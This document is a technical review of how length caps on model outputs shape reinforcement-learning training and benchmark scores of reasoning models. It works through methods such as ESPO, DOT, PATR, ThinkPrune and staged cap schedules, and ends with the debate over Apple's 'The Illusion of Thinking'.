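A model can also fail to use the reasoning it has. Wang and colleagues gave the unfinished reasoning to Jev, a model that chooses between options without writing any text. On questions where the limit had cut the reasoning short, Jev was right 65.0% of the time and the original models 57.0%, with both given the same last 1,000 tokens or so. Some of this gap probably comes from Jev's own knowledge, since with no reasoning to read it scored 68.0% on the full set of questions, compared with the original models' 53.4%.

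Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models after 10% to 90% of their usual reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning allowed. After early interruptions, though, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times as long. The accuracy of such answers partly reflects reasoning done after the cut. ScaleRL's limit on the length of the solution leaves less room for this.

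Telling models to hurry, without closing their reasoning, made some of them stop reasoning at once on harder tasks and give wrong answers. Wu and colleagues call this "panic" and attribute over 90% of the new errors to it.

Accuracy under interruption is the relevant measure if users will interrupt the model at a similar point. If users will let the model finish, forced answers can understate its ability, as they did by about 5 points in the multiple-choice test. In that case, training on forced answers also rewards the model for drawing conclusions from incomplete work, which it would rarely need to do in use.

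### Stopping outputs that seem to be failing

A program can also stop an output early because it will probably be wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, add such a rule to PPO. It starts with the gap between the model's most likely token and the one that the program actually drew:

gap = log(probability of the most likely token) − log(probability of the drawn token)

If the most likely token had a probability of 60% and the program drew one with 6%, the gap is 2.3. If it drew the most likely token, the gap is 0. ESPO normalizes the gaps and smooths them into a running score, z, which rises when unlikely tokens come close together. It compares z with V, the value function's estimate of the future reward, and stops the output when

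z > β × max(V, 0.2)

The rule therefore stops an output more readily when its prospects are poor. The program adjusts β to stop about 25% of outputs, and it leaves the rule off early in training until the value function has settled. A stopped output gets a reward of −1.

ESPO treats its own interruption as what Pardo and colleagues call a termination, although nothing in the task ended the output. This is right only if the output would have failed. To check, Li and colleagues let outputs continue past the stopping point and found that the rule would have lost 2.7% as false positives, meaning outputs that would have been right if allowed to finish. The paper describes this figure as a share of all outputs in one passage and of the right ones in another. If it is a share of all outputs and the rule stops 25% of them, about 11% of the stopped outputs would have been right. If it is a share of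 the right outputs, that percentage is lower. A failure label is therefore usually correct here, though mistakes could be more common than average on hard problems, where a right solution may need unlikely steps.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,192 tokens.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Average of three mathematics tests | Tokens generated in training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
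| PPO | 45.3% | 71.2% | 1,072 million |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 71.8% | 1,035 million |
| ESPO | 46.3% | 73.2% | 839 million |
| ESPO without the −1 reward | 43.7% | not given | 902 million |
| Random stops at the same rate | 42.4% | not given | 856 million |

Random stops saved almost as many tokens but lowered accuracy, so it matters which outputs the program stops and where. The 22% saving in tokens is clearer than the accuracy gain over PPO, which is only 1 point on AIME. All five versions of ESPO with a part removed or replaced scored below PPO on that test, so either the method needs all its parts or some of these differences are due to chance.

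The rule can miss a confident mistake, because the gaps stay small when the model strongly prefers the wrong step. Developers must also choose the target stopping rate. A target of 25% could do harm once the model solves more than 75% of its training problems, because there would be too few failures to stop.

### Trimming outputs on problems the model already solves

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers grew longer during training even on problems the model always solved. Such problems have zero advantages in GRPO, so they can't cause the growth themselves. The researchers suggest that habits useful on hard problems, such as writing "wait" or "however" and starting another check, carry over to easy ones.

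Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT) acts only on groups in which every output is right. It sets a cutoff at the mean length plus three standard deviations, shortens any output that exceeds the cutoff by at least 32 tokens, and runs the verifier again.

Suppose 31 correct outputs have 1,000 tokens each and another correct output has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation is 696, so DOT cuts the long output at 3,212 tokens. If the cut removes its answer, its reward falls to 0 and its advantage becomes −5.57, while the others get +0.18 each. If the answer came before the cut, all the rewards stay at 1 and the group still has no effect on training.

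The rule works only with a large group of outputs, and Wu and colleagues sample 32 per prompt. In a group of eight, no output can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so DOT would never cut anything.

The table shows results for the small DeepSeek model, trained with an ordinary cap of 8,000 tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Length (tokens) | AMC accuracy | Length (tokens) |
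|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30.0% | 15,498 | 64.1% | 10,316 |
| Full method | 52.2% | 5,151 | 80.6% | 3,140 |
| Without the outlier cut | 51.5% | 6,879 | 81.3% | 4,851 |
| Outlier cut in all groups | 47.8% | 5,071 | 79.7% | 3,014 |

Most of the improvement occurred without the outlier cut. The cut made outputs 25% shorter on AIME and 35% shorter on AMC, with almost the same accuracy. The effect is large for a rule that changed fewer than 0.5% of outputs, which may be partly because a lone outlier gets a strongly negative advantage. Applying the cut to all groups lowered the AIME score by 4.4 points, which supports restricting it to problems the model already solves.

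Training collapsed when DOT's cutoff was set at one or two standard deviations instead of three. DOT also doesn't save generation time, because it trims outputs after the model has written them.

Wu and colleagues say that DOT leaves hard problems unconstrained, but the ordinary cap still applies to answers to those problems. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on AIME 2024 before training, 73.2% after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and 65.3% after training with a cap of 4,000. A tight general cap can therefore still reduce accuracy when DOT is used.

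### Keeping pruned episodes in the group

Software agents can waste many turns on an attempt that is unlikely to succeed. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents that repair code in up to 50 turns. Their method, PATR, starts with four attempts at each task. Every 13 turns, a scorer rates the unfinished attempts from 0 to 1, and PATR splits each of the two best into two continuations. It prunes an attempt if its score is more than 0.5 below the median or if it repeats the same action six times. The score rule is conservative because it can apply only when the median is above 0.5.

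PATR keeps pruned attempts in the GRPO group as negative examples, which can preserve a training signal. If four completed attempts succeed and PATR prunes two others, leaving out the pruned ones makes every reward equal, so every advantage is zero. Keeping them with a reward of 0 gives each successful attempt an advantage of +0.71 and each pruned one an advantage of −1.41.

The researchers tested both choices with two scorers: a reward model trained to judge individual steps and a language model used as a judge. The table shows the share of the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified that the trained agents solved.

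| Scorer | Pruned attempts excluded | Pruned attempts kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step-by-step reward model | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Language model as judge | 23.4% | 26.0% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 22.2%. Keeping the pruned attempts improved results with both scorers, but by only 7 and 13 problems. Each agent tried each problem once, so chance could produce gaps of this size. Agents trained with the pruned attempts also used fewer turns, 24.4 against 26.4 with the reward model and 24.1 against 31.2 with the judge.

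Counting a pruned attempt as a failure is fair only if it would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues warn that an inaccurate scorer may prune useful attempts, and that their reward model may favour actions with longer responses. An attempt stuck in a loop is fairly safe to count as a failure, but one with a low score might still have recovered. Letting a sample of pruned attempts run to the end, as in the check on ESPO, would show how often they recover.

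## Raising and lowering the cap during training

Developers can also change the length cap during training. Many raise it in planned steps, for example from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, to save computation early. Others lower it to make a long-winded model more concise. Both changes affect which outputs earn a reward.

### Same code, different reward

If a program scores truncated outputs as wrong, its reward for an output y under a cap of T tokens is

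R_T(y) = 1 if |y| ≤ T and the answer is right, and 0 otherwise

where |y| is the length at which the model would end the output by itself. If a developer raises the cap from T₁ to T₂, no line of the scoring code has to change. But every right answer longer than T₁ and no longer than T₂ now earns 1 instead of 0, so the average reward rises by

P(T₁ < |y| ≤ T₂ and the answer is right)

before the model has learned anything.

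In GRPO, changing the cap can reverse the direction of the update. In the earlier group of eight, training discouraged two truncated outputs that would have been correct. If the cap is high enough for them to finish, training reinforces them instead. If the program masks truncated outputs, raising the cap adds those that can now finish to the update. DAPO's soft length penalty also shifts with the cap, so raising it can remove a half-point penalty from a long correct answer.

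### The first steps after a rise

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs under a cap of 8,000 tokens. Sixty are right, 30 are wrong, and the cap cuts off the other 10. The 90 finished outputs average 3,600 tokens. The developer then raises the cap to 16,000, and the 10 truncated outputs continue. Seven of them finish, three with a right answer and four with a wrong one, at an average of 11,000 tokens. The other three reach the new cap.

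| | Cap of 8,000 | Cap of 16,000, same model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Truncation rate | 10% | 3% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy of finished outputs | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Mean recorded length (tokens) | 4,040 | 4,490 |

The reward rises although the model is no better at the task. Accuracy among finished outputs falls slightly because the additional finished outputs are long, and long outputs are wrong more often. The immediate increase in mean length can't exceed the old truncation rate times the increase in the cap, which is 800 tokens here.

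Long correct answers then start to get positive advantages, so training tends to lengthen outputs over the next few hundred steps. The truncation rate may rise again as outputs approach the new cap.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the predecessor of the Nvidia project that compared masking at four caps, describes raising the cap while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Under an 8K cap, accuracy on AIME 2024 first dropped as the model learned to compress its reasoning, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Within 500 steps of the increase to 16K, the average training output grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens and AIME accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off until the next increase. Letting cut-off outputs run longer probably can't explain all the growth in length, since at least 31% of outputs would have had to be hitting the old cap.

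DeepSeek raised the cap once while training R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) gives the maximum as 32,768 tokens until about step 8,200 and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200 steps. The paper reports a "substantial jump" in both performance and response length at the change and attributes the jump to the higher cap.

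The timing makes that explanation plausible, though no parallel run kept the old cap for comparison. If any outputs were reaching the old cap of 32,768 tokens, part of the jump in length must also come from those outputs being allowed to run longer. The result applies only to R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues set the maximum at 32,768 tokens in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself.

### DeepScaleR and the cost of long outputs

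The usual schedule of rising caps comes from DeepScaleR, a project that trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Luo, Tan and colleagues started with a cap of 8K tokens and raised it to 16K at step 1,040 and 24K at step 1,520. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

They chose this schedule to save compute. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's training directly, with outputs of at least 32K tokens and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU hours even for a model this small. DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours, about an eighteenth of that. This ratio overstates what the schedule saves, because the project also started from a model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, and the 70,000-hour estimate is for a different training plan.

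The reported scores for each stage are inconsistent. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, gives 33% at the end of the 8K stage, but 43% at the end of the 16K stage and 38% at the start of the 24K stage. The card for the same team's later coding model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, lists 33%, 38% and 43% for the three stages, so 38% is probably the right figure for 16K. The DeepScaleR card also gives a starting score of 22.9%, well below the 28.8% that Luo and colleagues report. The lower score may come from a test with an 8K limit, in which case some of the gains between stages would come simply from giving answers more room.

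At step 1,040, the team also doubled the number of outputs per prompt from 8 to 16 and moved from 8 GPUs to 32. With more outputs per prompt, GRPO is more likely to sample a right answer to a hard problem, which could have helped even with an 8K cap. DeepScaleR therefore shows that a small model can improve a great deal under a rising cap, but not how much it would have improved under a constant one.

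Later projects adopted the schedule. The same team trained the larger DeepCoder-14B with caps of 16K and then 32K tokens, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 54% to 58%. That run masked truncated outputs. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) instead counts them as failures, and presents the resulting pressure to answer concisely as an advantage of a short first stage. Its 32-billion-parameter model wrote much shorter outputs than a Skywork model of the same size, with little difference in accuracy.

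### A constant cap against a rising one

He et al. ran the comparison that DeepScaleR lacks. They trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model twice with the same settings apart from the length cap. The cap was 16K throughout one run and rose from 8K to 16K after step 540 in the other.

Both runs reached about 60% on AIME 2024. The staged run was behind when its cap was raised, but its output length and accuracy began to rise immediately, and it caught up within roughly 500 steps. Over 1,000 steps it saved about 100 hours of training. Some of that time was saved after the increase, because its outputs were still shorter than the other run's.

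The schedules could still differ by a few points in final score, because each score averages eight attempts per problem and each schedule had only one run. If attempts vary about as much as in Nvidia's AIME tests, each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The time saving is easier to trust, since shorter outputs take less time to generate.

In the separate Skywork run described earlier, starting with a low cap did not appear to damage the model's ability to use long reasoning. The 8K stage more than halved output length without lowering accuracy in tests with a 32K limit, and the model improved again in later stages. He and colleagues conclude that the low initial cap preserved the model's potential.

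*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model series from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its researchers used a smaller experimental model to compare a constant cap of 64K with one that rose to 64K in stages. The staged run lost accuracy early and never caught up, while the constant-cap run kept improving.

According to *GLM-4.5*, supervised training had already taught the model to write responses of up to 64K tokens. A lower cap in reinforcement learning then made it "unlearn" this ability, and the last stage could not fully restore it. The paper calls the drop irreversible, but a run of limited length is weak evidence for that, since Skywork's staged model needed about 500 steps to catch up. A schedule that allows eventual recovery may still be a poor choice if the recovery uses up the computation saved at the beginning.

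### Why the results might differ

Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, usually writes short answers, so a low cap cuts off little of its reasoning. The distilled models in the DeepScaleR and Skywork experiments wrote long outputs, but Skywork's results suggest that they needed only part of that length. The model in the GLM-4.5 experiment may have needed more of its output length.

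*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) suggests why shortening outputs can either raise or lower accuracy. Across three models and two kinds of task, the chance that a single output was right rose with average length up to a point and then fell. The most common answer among many samples kept getting more accurate as outputs grew longer, but individual samples also differed from it more often.

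Suppose that, with moderately long outputs, the most common answer is right for 60% of problems and 90% of samples agree with it. Ignoring right answers among the samples that disagree, a single output is right 54% of the time. If longer outputs make the most common answer right for 70% of problems but only 75% of samples agree with it, a single output is right 52.5% of the time. Shortening a model's outputs can maintain or even raise its accuracy if they start out longer than the best length, but lowers it straight away if they start at or below that length.

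The effect of the first cap depends on how long the model's outputs normally are. Skywork's 8K cap initially stopped about 40% of outputs, so most attempts could still earn a reward. In Liu and colleagues' LASER experiments with hard cuts, more than 45% of outputs were truncated at the start and more than 10% still were after 200 steps. If the first cap stops 90% of a model's outputs, nearly all its rewards come from easy problems or unusually short solutions. Applying Skywork's 8K cap to a model that typically writes 30,000 tokens would require a much larger change in behaviour than Skywork's training did.

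The final caps also differ. Skywork's comparison ended at 16K, so the staged run only had to match what a model can do in 16,000 tokens, while the GLM-4.5 experiment aimed for 64K. An early stage could damage a model's ability to sustain reasoning over 50,000 tokens without affecting its reasoning over 10,000, and Skywork's tests could not detect that because they had a 32K limit.

These explanations fit the published results, but the two comparisons differ in too many ways to distinguish between the explanations. A better experiment would train copies of one starting model with different first caps, such as the lengths that 50%, 75% and 95% of its outputs stay below, and then use the same final cap for all of them. If unlearning is the problem, the run with the lowest first cap should recover most slowly. Repeating the experiment with a base model would show how much the results depend on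 the reasoning that the starting model already has.

The answer also depends on what the final cap is for. Losing long reasoning during an 8K stage may not matter if the model will face a 16K limit in use. It would matter if developers want the model to reason for 64K tokens and use the early caps only to save computation.

### Deciding when to raise the cap

DeepScaleR and Skywork started with low caps that cut off many outputs. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a gentler schedule. After training a model with a 40K cap, the researchers raised the cap to 48K, 56K, 64K, 72K and finally 80K.

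They raised the cap once the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is to a model, had stopped changing and the 99th percentile of output length, which only 1% of outputs exceed, was getting close to the cap. Few outputs therefore reach the cap before it goes up. At a truncation rate of 1%, raising the cap by 8,000 tokens can immediately add at most 80 tokens to the mean length, so the reward function changes only slightly at each step.

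Even so, MiniMax's researchers ran into serious trouble late in each stage. Wrong outputs were getting longer much faster than right ones and often reached the limit first. Text close to the cap would then come mostly from wrong outputs, so an update that lowers the probability of all their tokens would discourage whatever tends to appear late in a long output, including sound reasoning. Raising the cap gives the wrong outputs more room but doesn't stop them from growing.

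The researchers also changed the training data for the longer caps. They used the 40K model to select problems and reduced the share of synthetic reasoning data, which had made long training unstable. A developer who copied only the sequence of caps might get a different result.

A rising cap can also work too well. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group and several universities trained a trillion-parameter base model. They gradually raised the cap on response length during the first stage of reinforcement learning. They also summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by the length of each output, which gave long correct answers more weight.

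This taught the model to reason, but its outputs became very long and repetitive. Training also became unstable as small numerical differences built up between the software that generates outputs and the software that updates the model. Tang and colleagues dealt with both problems by returning to the original base model and training it to imitate shortened outputs. For each prompt, they took the shortest correct output from the trained model and had that model remove passages it identified as redundant.

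The second stage of reinforcement learning started from this more concise model. It divided each output's loss by its length, so that long outputs no longer counted for more. A third stage introduced different modes for problems that need more or less reasoning. The schedule therefore encourages longer outputs while the model's outputs are short, then controls length through the choice of outputs the model imitates and how much each output counts in the loss.

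### Lowering the cap

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shortens outputs by lowering the cap in steps, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. An answer earns a reward only if it is correct and within the current limit, so some correct answers that earned a reward in one round are too long to earn one in the next. The prompt also includes the limit, so the model can in principle adapt its answer to fit.

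After each round, Hou and colleagues test the saved versions of the model on older AIME problems. They keep those whose accuracy is at least 90% of the original model's and start the next round from the one with the shortest outputs.

They tried this on three models: the small DeepSeek model, DeepScaleR, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests and average length in tokens. All tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

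| Starting model | Before | Cap of 4,000 | Directly to 2,000 | 4,000 → 3,000 → 2,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 | 58.2%, 5,232 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7%, 5,914 | 64.0%, 4,037 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 83.5%, 5,300 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

For the two small models, lowering the cap in steps worked better than going directly to 2,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model's outputs were 23% shorter with slightly higher accuracy, and DeepScaleR was 1.5 points more accurate at about the same length. For QwQ-32B, the steps made outputs shorter but did not improve accuracy. The models trained in steps also had three rounds of training instead of one, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training. A run with all three rounds capped at 2,000 tokens would test this.

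The small DeepSeek model, which had no earlier reinforcement learning, kept its average accuracy while using about two thirds fewer tokens. The other two models, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost accuracy. Practice on mathematics problems may have offset some of the damage for the DeepSeek model, while the others had less left to gain from it. On AIME 2024 alone, accuracy had fallen for all three by the end, from 29.4% to 27.1% for the DeepSeek model, from 40.3% to 36.5% for DeepScaleR and from 78.8% to 72.5% for QwQ-32B.

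The selection rule helps keep these losses small. In the LASER paper, Liu and colleagues trained the same DeepSeek model with a single hard cap in each run, and their method had no such rule. A cap of 6,144 tokens, for example, lowered average accuracy from 56.9% to 52.3% and average length to 2,009 tokens. Their models' outputs were far shorter than those of any model in the ThinkPrune table, so ThinkPrune's smaller losses partly reflect stopping before outputs became that short. The two studies also used different training data and prompts.

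Hou and colleagues cut QwQ-32B's average AIME output from about 14,000 to 8,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when they shortened it further. This apparent threshold resembles the best length described above, although where it falls will depend on the model and the problems.

The trained models often wrote more than their training cap allowed. With a cap of 4,000, the DeepSeek model still averaged 8,301 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that it could still reason at length about hard problems, but repetition in a minority of outputs could produce the same average. If 85% of outputs averaged 4,000 tokens and the other 15% repeated themselves until the test limit of 32,768, the mean would also be about 8,300. The share of outputs that reached the test limit would help distinguish the two cases.

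Some of the removed text was clearly dispensable. On easier problems, the pruned DeepSeek model used fewer phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction and slightly fewer that signal checking, while phrases associated with calculation became slightly more frequent. When Hou and colleagues forced the original and pruned models to answer after the same amount of reasoning, the pruned model was more accurate. That is an improvement for users with a tight limit, even if the original model does better without one.

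*SIRI* (2025) reports that the other compression methods it examined scored well below DeepScaleR. It proposes alternating compression with further reinforcement learning so that accuracy can keep improving.

The results in *ThinkPrune* also suggest that the order of the stages matters. DeepScaleR had trained under a rising cap before Hou and colleagues lowered the cap, and it finished at 63.2% with 3,370 tokens. The original DeepSeek model, which went straight to the falling caps, finished at 57.4% with 3,574. The order alone can't explain the difference, because DeepScaleR had also received 3,800 GPU-hours of additional training. But DeepScaleR kept most of what it had learned under the higher caps after the cap was lowered.

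## Changing the cap when a model is tested

Changing the length cap in a test doesn't change the model, but it can change the score more than training does. As in training, the score depends on both the model's ability to solve a problem and its ability to finish within the cap.

### One model under seven caps

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and varied only the cap. The software always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding), so sampling added no randomness.

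| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain came between 128 and 512 tokens, as outputs began to finish. At 256 tokens, 40.8% of outputs finished but 51.55% earned credit, so more than a tenth of all outputs must have stated the right answer before reaching the cap. A stricter rule that gave credit only to finished outputs would have counted these as wrong.

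The same model does much worse under a low cap when it reasons before answering. With the model's reasoning mode on, a cap of 256 tokens cut off every output before the reasoning ended, and accuracy was 8.4%. Verma therefore recommends counting reasoning and answer tokens separately where the output format allows it.

### Bounds on the score without a cap

The truncation rate limits how much a higher cap could change a score. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are finished and right, 20% are finished and wrong, and 10% are truncated. Accuracy without a cap is 70% if none of the truncated answers would have been right and 80% if all of them would have been. In general,

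s ≤ accuracy without a cap ≤ s + t

where s is the share of all outputs that are finished and right, and t is the truncation rate. Right answers in truncated outputs don't count towards s, because the model might have changed them.

The bounds hold only if the finished answers stay the same under the higher cap. They stay the same if the higher cap only lets truncated outputs continue, but they may change if the prompt includes the model's length limit or if the tester samples the outputs again.

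Where the true figure falls between the bounds depends on how many of the truncated outputs would have been correct if they had finished. Accuracy among the finished outputs is a poor guide to this. *The Coupling Tax* reports that 99.0% of the outputs that finished within 512 tokens were correct, but the longer outputs would probably have been less accurate.

A higher cap may also let very few more outputs finish. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* repeated a test with a cap of 64K tokens instead of 32K, and the truncation rates stayed about the same because most outputs that exceeded 32K also exceeded 64K. The scores at 32K were therefore close to what the models could achieve with twice the limit.

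Raising the cap can let many truncated outputs finish without changing a study's conclusion. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how reliably researchers can label training problems by difficulty, raised its cap from 1,024 tokens to 5,120, and the truncation rate fell from 9.6% to 3.2%. Of the problems that either test placed in the difficulty-defined set, about 90% were in both sets. Two tests with the same cap agreed on about 88%, so changing the cap changed the set no more than repeating the test did. The paper notes that this check covers only the labels. Its training runs also used the lower cap and might have gone differently with a higher one.

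### When two models change places

A model that answers briefly can outscore a slower but more accurate model under a low cap and fall behind it under a high one. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four models with caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens and counted truncated outputs as wrong. The table includes MATH-500 (competition math problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions).

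| Test | Cap | Best model | Second-best model |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | Llama-3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA | 512 | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

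The leads at 4,096 tokens on MATH-500 and GPQA are small enough to be due to chance. The GPQA result at 512 tokens is a poor measure of scientific knowledge, since the top model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap truncated 59.7% of Qwen3 32B's GPQA answers but only 0.5% of Llama-3.3 70B's, so Qwen's accuracy without a cap could lie anywhere in a range of almost 60 points.

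Comparing only finished outputs does not give the true ranking either. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B leads on the full set of problems, but Qwen3 32B leads on those that all four models finished. The problems that all four finish tend to be easier. On GPQA, they finished only 71 of the 198 problems in common, and GPT-OSS 20B got 85.9% of these right, compared with 51.0% overall.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that a higher cap turned right answers into wrong ones on 3% to 19% of problems, even when they considered only finished outputs. They attribute this to "overthinking", but their test used greedy decoding, so an output that ends after 400 tokens under a cap of 512 should be identical under a cap of 4,096. The changes more likely come from small numerical differences between runs. Verma found that changing only one component of the software that runs a model altered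 the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

### GRPO against rejection sampling

Truncation matters most in a comparison when it affects one side more than the other. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which samples many outputs, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompts, verifier and cap of 4,352 tokens. A typical problem asks for a count or a median after several filters and transformations are applied to a range of integers.

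Chaudhry set the cap by measuring the lengths of the starting model's correct answers, taking the highest 99th percentile across the problem types and adding 25%. A truncated output always scored 0. Training with GRPO, one of the two methods, made the model's outputs longer, so a cap that had been generous before training became tight.

One model's lead over another is smallest if all of the leading model's truncated outputs would have been wrong and all of the other model's would have been right. With the curated prompts, which the starting model solved sometimes but not always, GRPO scored 77.8% and RFT 66.9%, with 3.1% of RFT's outputs truncated. GRPO's lead is therefore at least 77.8 − (66.9 + 3.1) = 7.8 points. The opposite assumption gives the largest possible lead.

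| Training prompts | GRPO: accuracy, truncated | RFT: accuracy, truncated | Observed lead | Possible lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 74.3%, 3.0% | 65.9%, 2.4% | 8.4 | 6.0 to 11.4 |
| Mixed | 78.8%, 8.7% | 69.6%, 2.0% | 9.2 | 7.2 to 17.9 |
| Curated | 77.8%, 7.6% | 66.9%, 3.1% | 10.9 | 7.8 to 18.4 |

GRPO stays ahead in all three comparisons, and its smallest possible lead ranges from 6.0 to 7.8 points. These bounds account only for truncation. When Chaudhry ran the same model on a different machine, 6% to 10% of the problems changed between right and wrong, and accuracy on this test moved by up to 2.3 points. If GRPO's score fell by 2.3 points and the other score rose by the same amount, the lowest bound would drop from 6.0 points to 1.4.

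A harder test had problems with wider ranges and more steps than any in training. The cap truncated 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' outputs on this test, depending on the run. With the curated prompts, GRPO scored 31.5% with 34.8% truncated, and RFT scored 28.5% with 14.8% truncated. By the same arithmetic, the difference could be anything from 11.8 points in RFT's favour to 37.8 points in GRPO's favour. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from this test.

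Chaudhry then retested some of the models with a cap of 8,704 tokens. With the curated prompts, GRPO's lead grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the main test and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the harder one. This suggests the original cap had hidden part of GRPO's advantage. Chaudhry calls the retest exploratory because the decision to run it came after the first results. The higher cap still truncated 11% to 31% of this GRPO group's outputs on the harder test.

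### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough, and critics blamed the output limit. The group had tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, with up to 64,000 tokens per output. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. They began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Near the size at which they failed completely, they also started to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below the limit.

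Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. *Lost in Context* (2026) gives about 25 for Claude models, in a wordier format. The table shows the minimum length of a full answer, excluding any reasoning.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 25,575 |
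| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 102,375 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 204,775 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens makes 13 disks impossible to solve, and 12 as well if each move takes 25 tokens. It can't directly explain failures at 8. Lawsen's first version put the maximum at 6 or 7 disks by assuming that models repeat the full list of moves at every step. In the revised version, Lawsen drops this assumption and accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen argues instead that the models choose to shorten their answers, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

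Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make wrong moves early, around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 with 10. This is strong evidence that neither the length limit nor deliberate shortening is the main cause, because a list that only stops early should be correct up to where it stops. They did remove puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, is that some cases have no solution, which is unrelated to output length. Pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, but point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

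Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can state a well-known algorithm, but not that they can carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models they tested still failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

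Later tests also suggest that the cap was not the main problem with the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used up to 8 disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no output reached the limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, which kept each output short. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs, and the hardest case was five pairs with a boat that holds three.

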